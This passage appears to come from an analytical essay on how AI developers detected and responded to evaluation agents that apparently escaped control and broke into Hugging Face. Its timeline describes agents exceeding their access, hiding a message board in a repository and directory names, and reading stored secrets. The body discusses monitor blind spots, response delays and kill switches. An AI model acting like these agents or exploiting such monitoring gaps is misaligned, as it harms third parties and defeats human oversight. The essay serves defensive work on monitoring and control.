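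| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | A second alert led responders to an unauthorised administrator account | Took the repository offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | – | – | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
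| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | None reported | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None reported | None reported |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
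| 20 July | – | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked all further ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That conclusion is fair for the days of the attack, but it does not apply to the earlier alarm.

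OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have taken signs of hacking as normal because ExploitGym sets hacking tasks. An anomaly detector that compares new runs with past ExploitGym runs could make the same mistake.

On 5 July, responders treated the problem mainly as a security fault. They closed the known weakness, reported it to the repository's maker and removed the shared password that agents had used. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the agents created another within three days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. So they fixed the repository and let the evaluations resume without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

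There may also have been pressure to keep testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives new models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The newspaper relied on emails it had seen and on unnamed employees, and its account isn't specifically about the decision of 27 June.

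OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, including monitors for its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate after the break-in, when it had already improved the monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. A day's warning is also much less than the two weeks' warning that the June alert gave.

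Even when staff did act, on 19 July, they were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. At one action every ten seconds, a single agent could take about 2,000 actions in that time. During those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

That alert is one of the few in OpenAI's account that resemble anomaly detection. The tool flagged "unusual" activity by the repository's accounts, which suggests that it compares activity with what is normal, although it may also use fixed rules. It did not need to detect reward hacking or read the agents' messages.

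### Blocking the action and ending the task

In August 2026, Anthropic described a classifier that intervenes without waiting for a person. It looks for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape the environment, and unexpected internet access. When it flags any of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

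With this arrangement, the agent takes no further actions while someone reviews the alarm, but each false alarm ends a whole task. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the new classifier. At the rate of its Claude Code classifier, most long harmless runs would end early. For no more than 5% of harmless 264-action runs to end early, the rate would have to be below about one false alarm per 5,100 actions. The anomaly detectors described earlier have much higher rates, so they are better suited to starting a slower check or pausing a run than to ending one.

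Ending a task does little harm in an evaluation, because the developer can run it again. But if unusual but legitimate solutions trigger more false alarms, the results will understate what the model can do. A user would be much more annoyed to lose a job that had been running for three days, so OpenAI's approach of pausing and asking seems better for long sessions.

An automatic stop can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. An agent acting once every ten seconds would take 900 actions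 in that time.

The damage seems to have been small. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent asked the chatbot a test question and then sent 18 requests for help with its task. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet. Monitoring did detect this one, but the argument also depended on having a way to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

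A company can hold drills to check that it can stop an agent before it needs to. Each week, it could plant a harmless forbidden action in a run and measure the time from that action until the agent stops. A test that ends when someone acknowledges the alert would have recorded 18 minutes for the September case.

### Who answers the alarm

Every alarm needs a named owner who must either explain why it is harmless or pass it to someone who can act. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board in May, but this didn't lead to a response. OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

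The owner needs authority to stop the run without first persuading the people who are waiting for its results. Someone must also approve any restart, and that person should ask for an explanation of what the agents were doing and proof that the known weakness is fixed. On 7 July, OpenAI could have offered only the proof. Someone must also be responsible for telling outsiders who may have been harmed. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached one of the agency's websites.

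For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the run continued although nobody had established that the alarm was false. Under the new rule, an agent that acts every ten seconds can still take 180 actions in 30 minutes, or 360 if the notification also takes 30 minutes to arrive, which is OpenAI's target for its monitors. The company is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. If the 30-minute rule applied to the September alert, someone should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

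Only a few alarms can have such a short deadline. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. At 30 minutes each, 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or five person-years. Investigators have to take the most serious incidents first, and a minor one may wait weeks.

Minor signals can be important in combination. Suppose 2% of acceptable runs make some odd request to a shared service. Among 1,200 runs in a day, about 24 would make it, and chance would rarely push the number above 40. If 60 runs make the request in one day, something has probably changed, although no reviewer would open any of those runs for that request alone. The cause could be harmless, such as a broken download link, so someone has to read a few of the runs to find out.

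The package repository would have suited this kind of count. Agents had access to it so they could download software, so they should rarely have written files to it. OpenAI dates the first file they wrote to 20 April, almost three months before the attack. If the logs separated writing from downloading, a daily count of written files could have shown the change even if nobody understood the messages. The agents later hid messages in directory names instead of files, so the count would also have had to include new directories.

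Reports from people also need to be combined. If OpenAI had kept one record of everything strange that happened to the repository, the responders on 5 July could have found both the May sighting and the 27 June alert before letting the evaluations resume.
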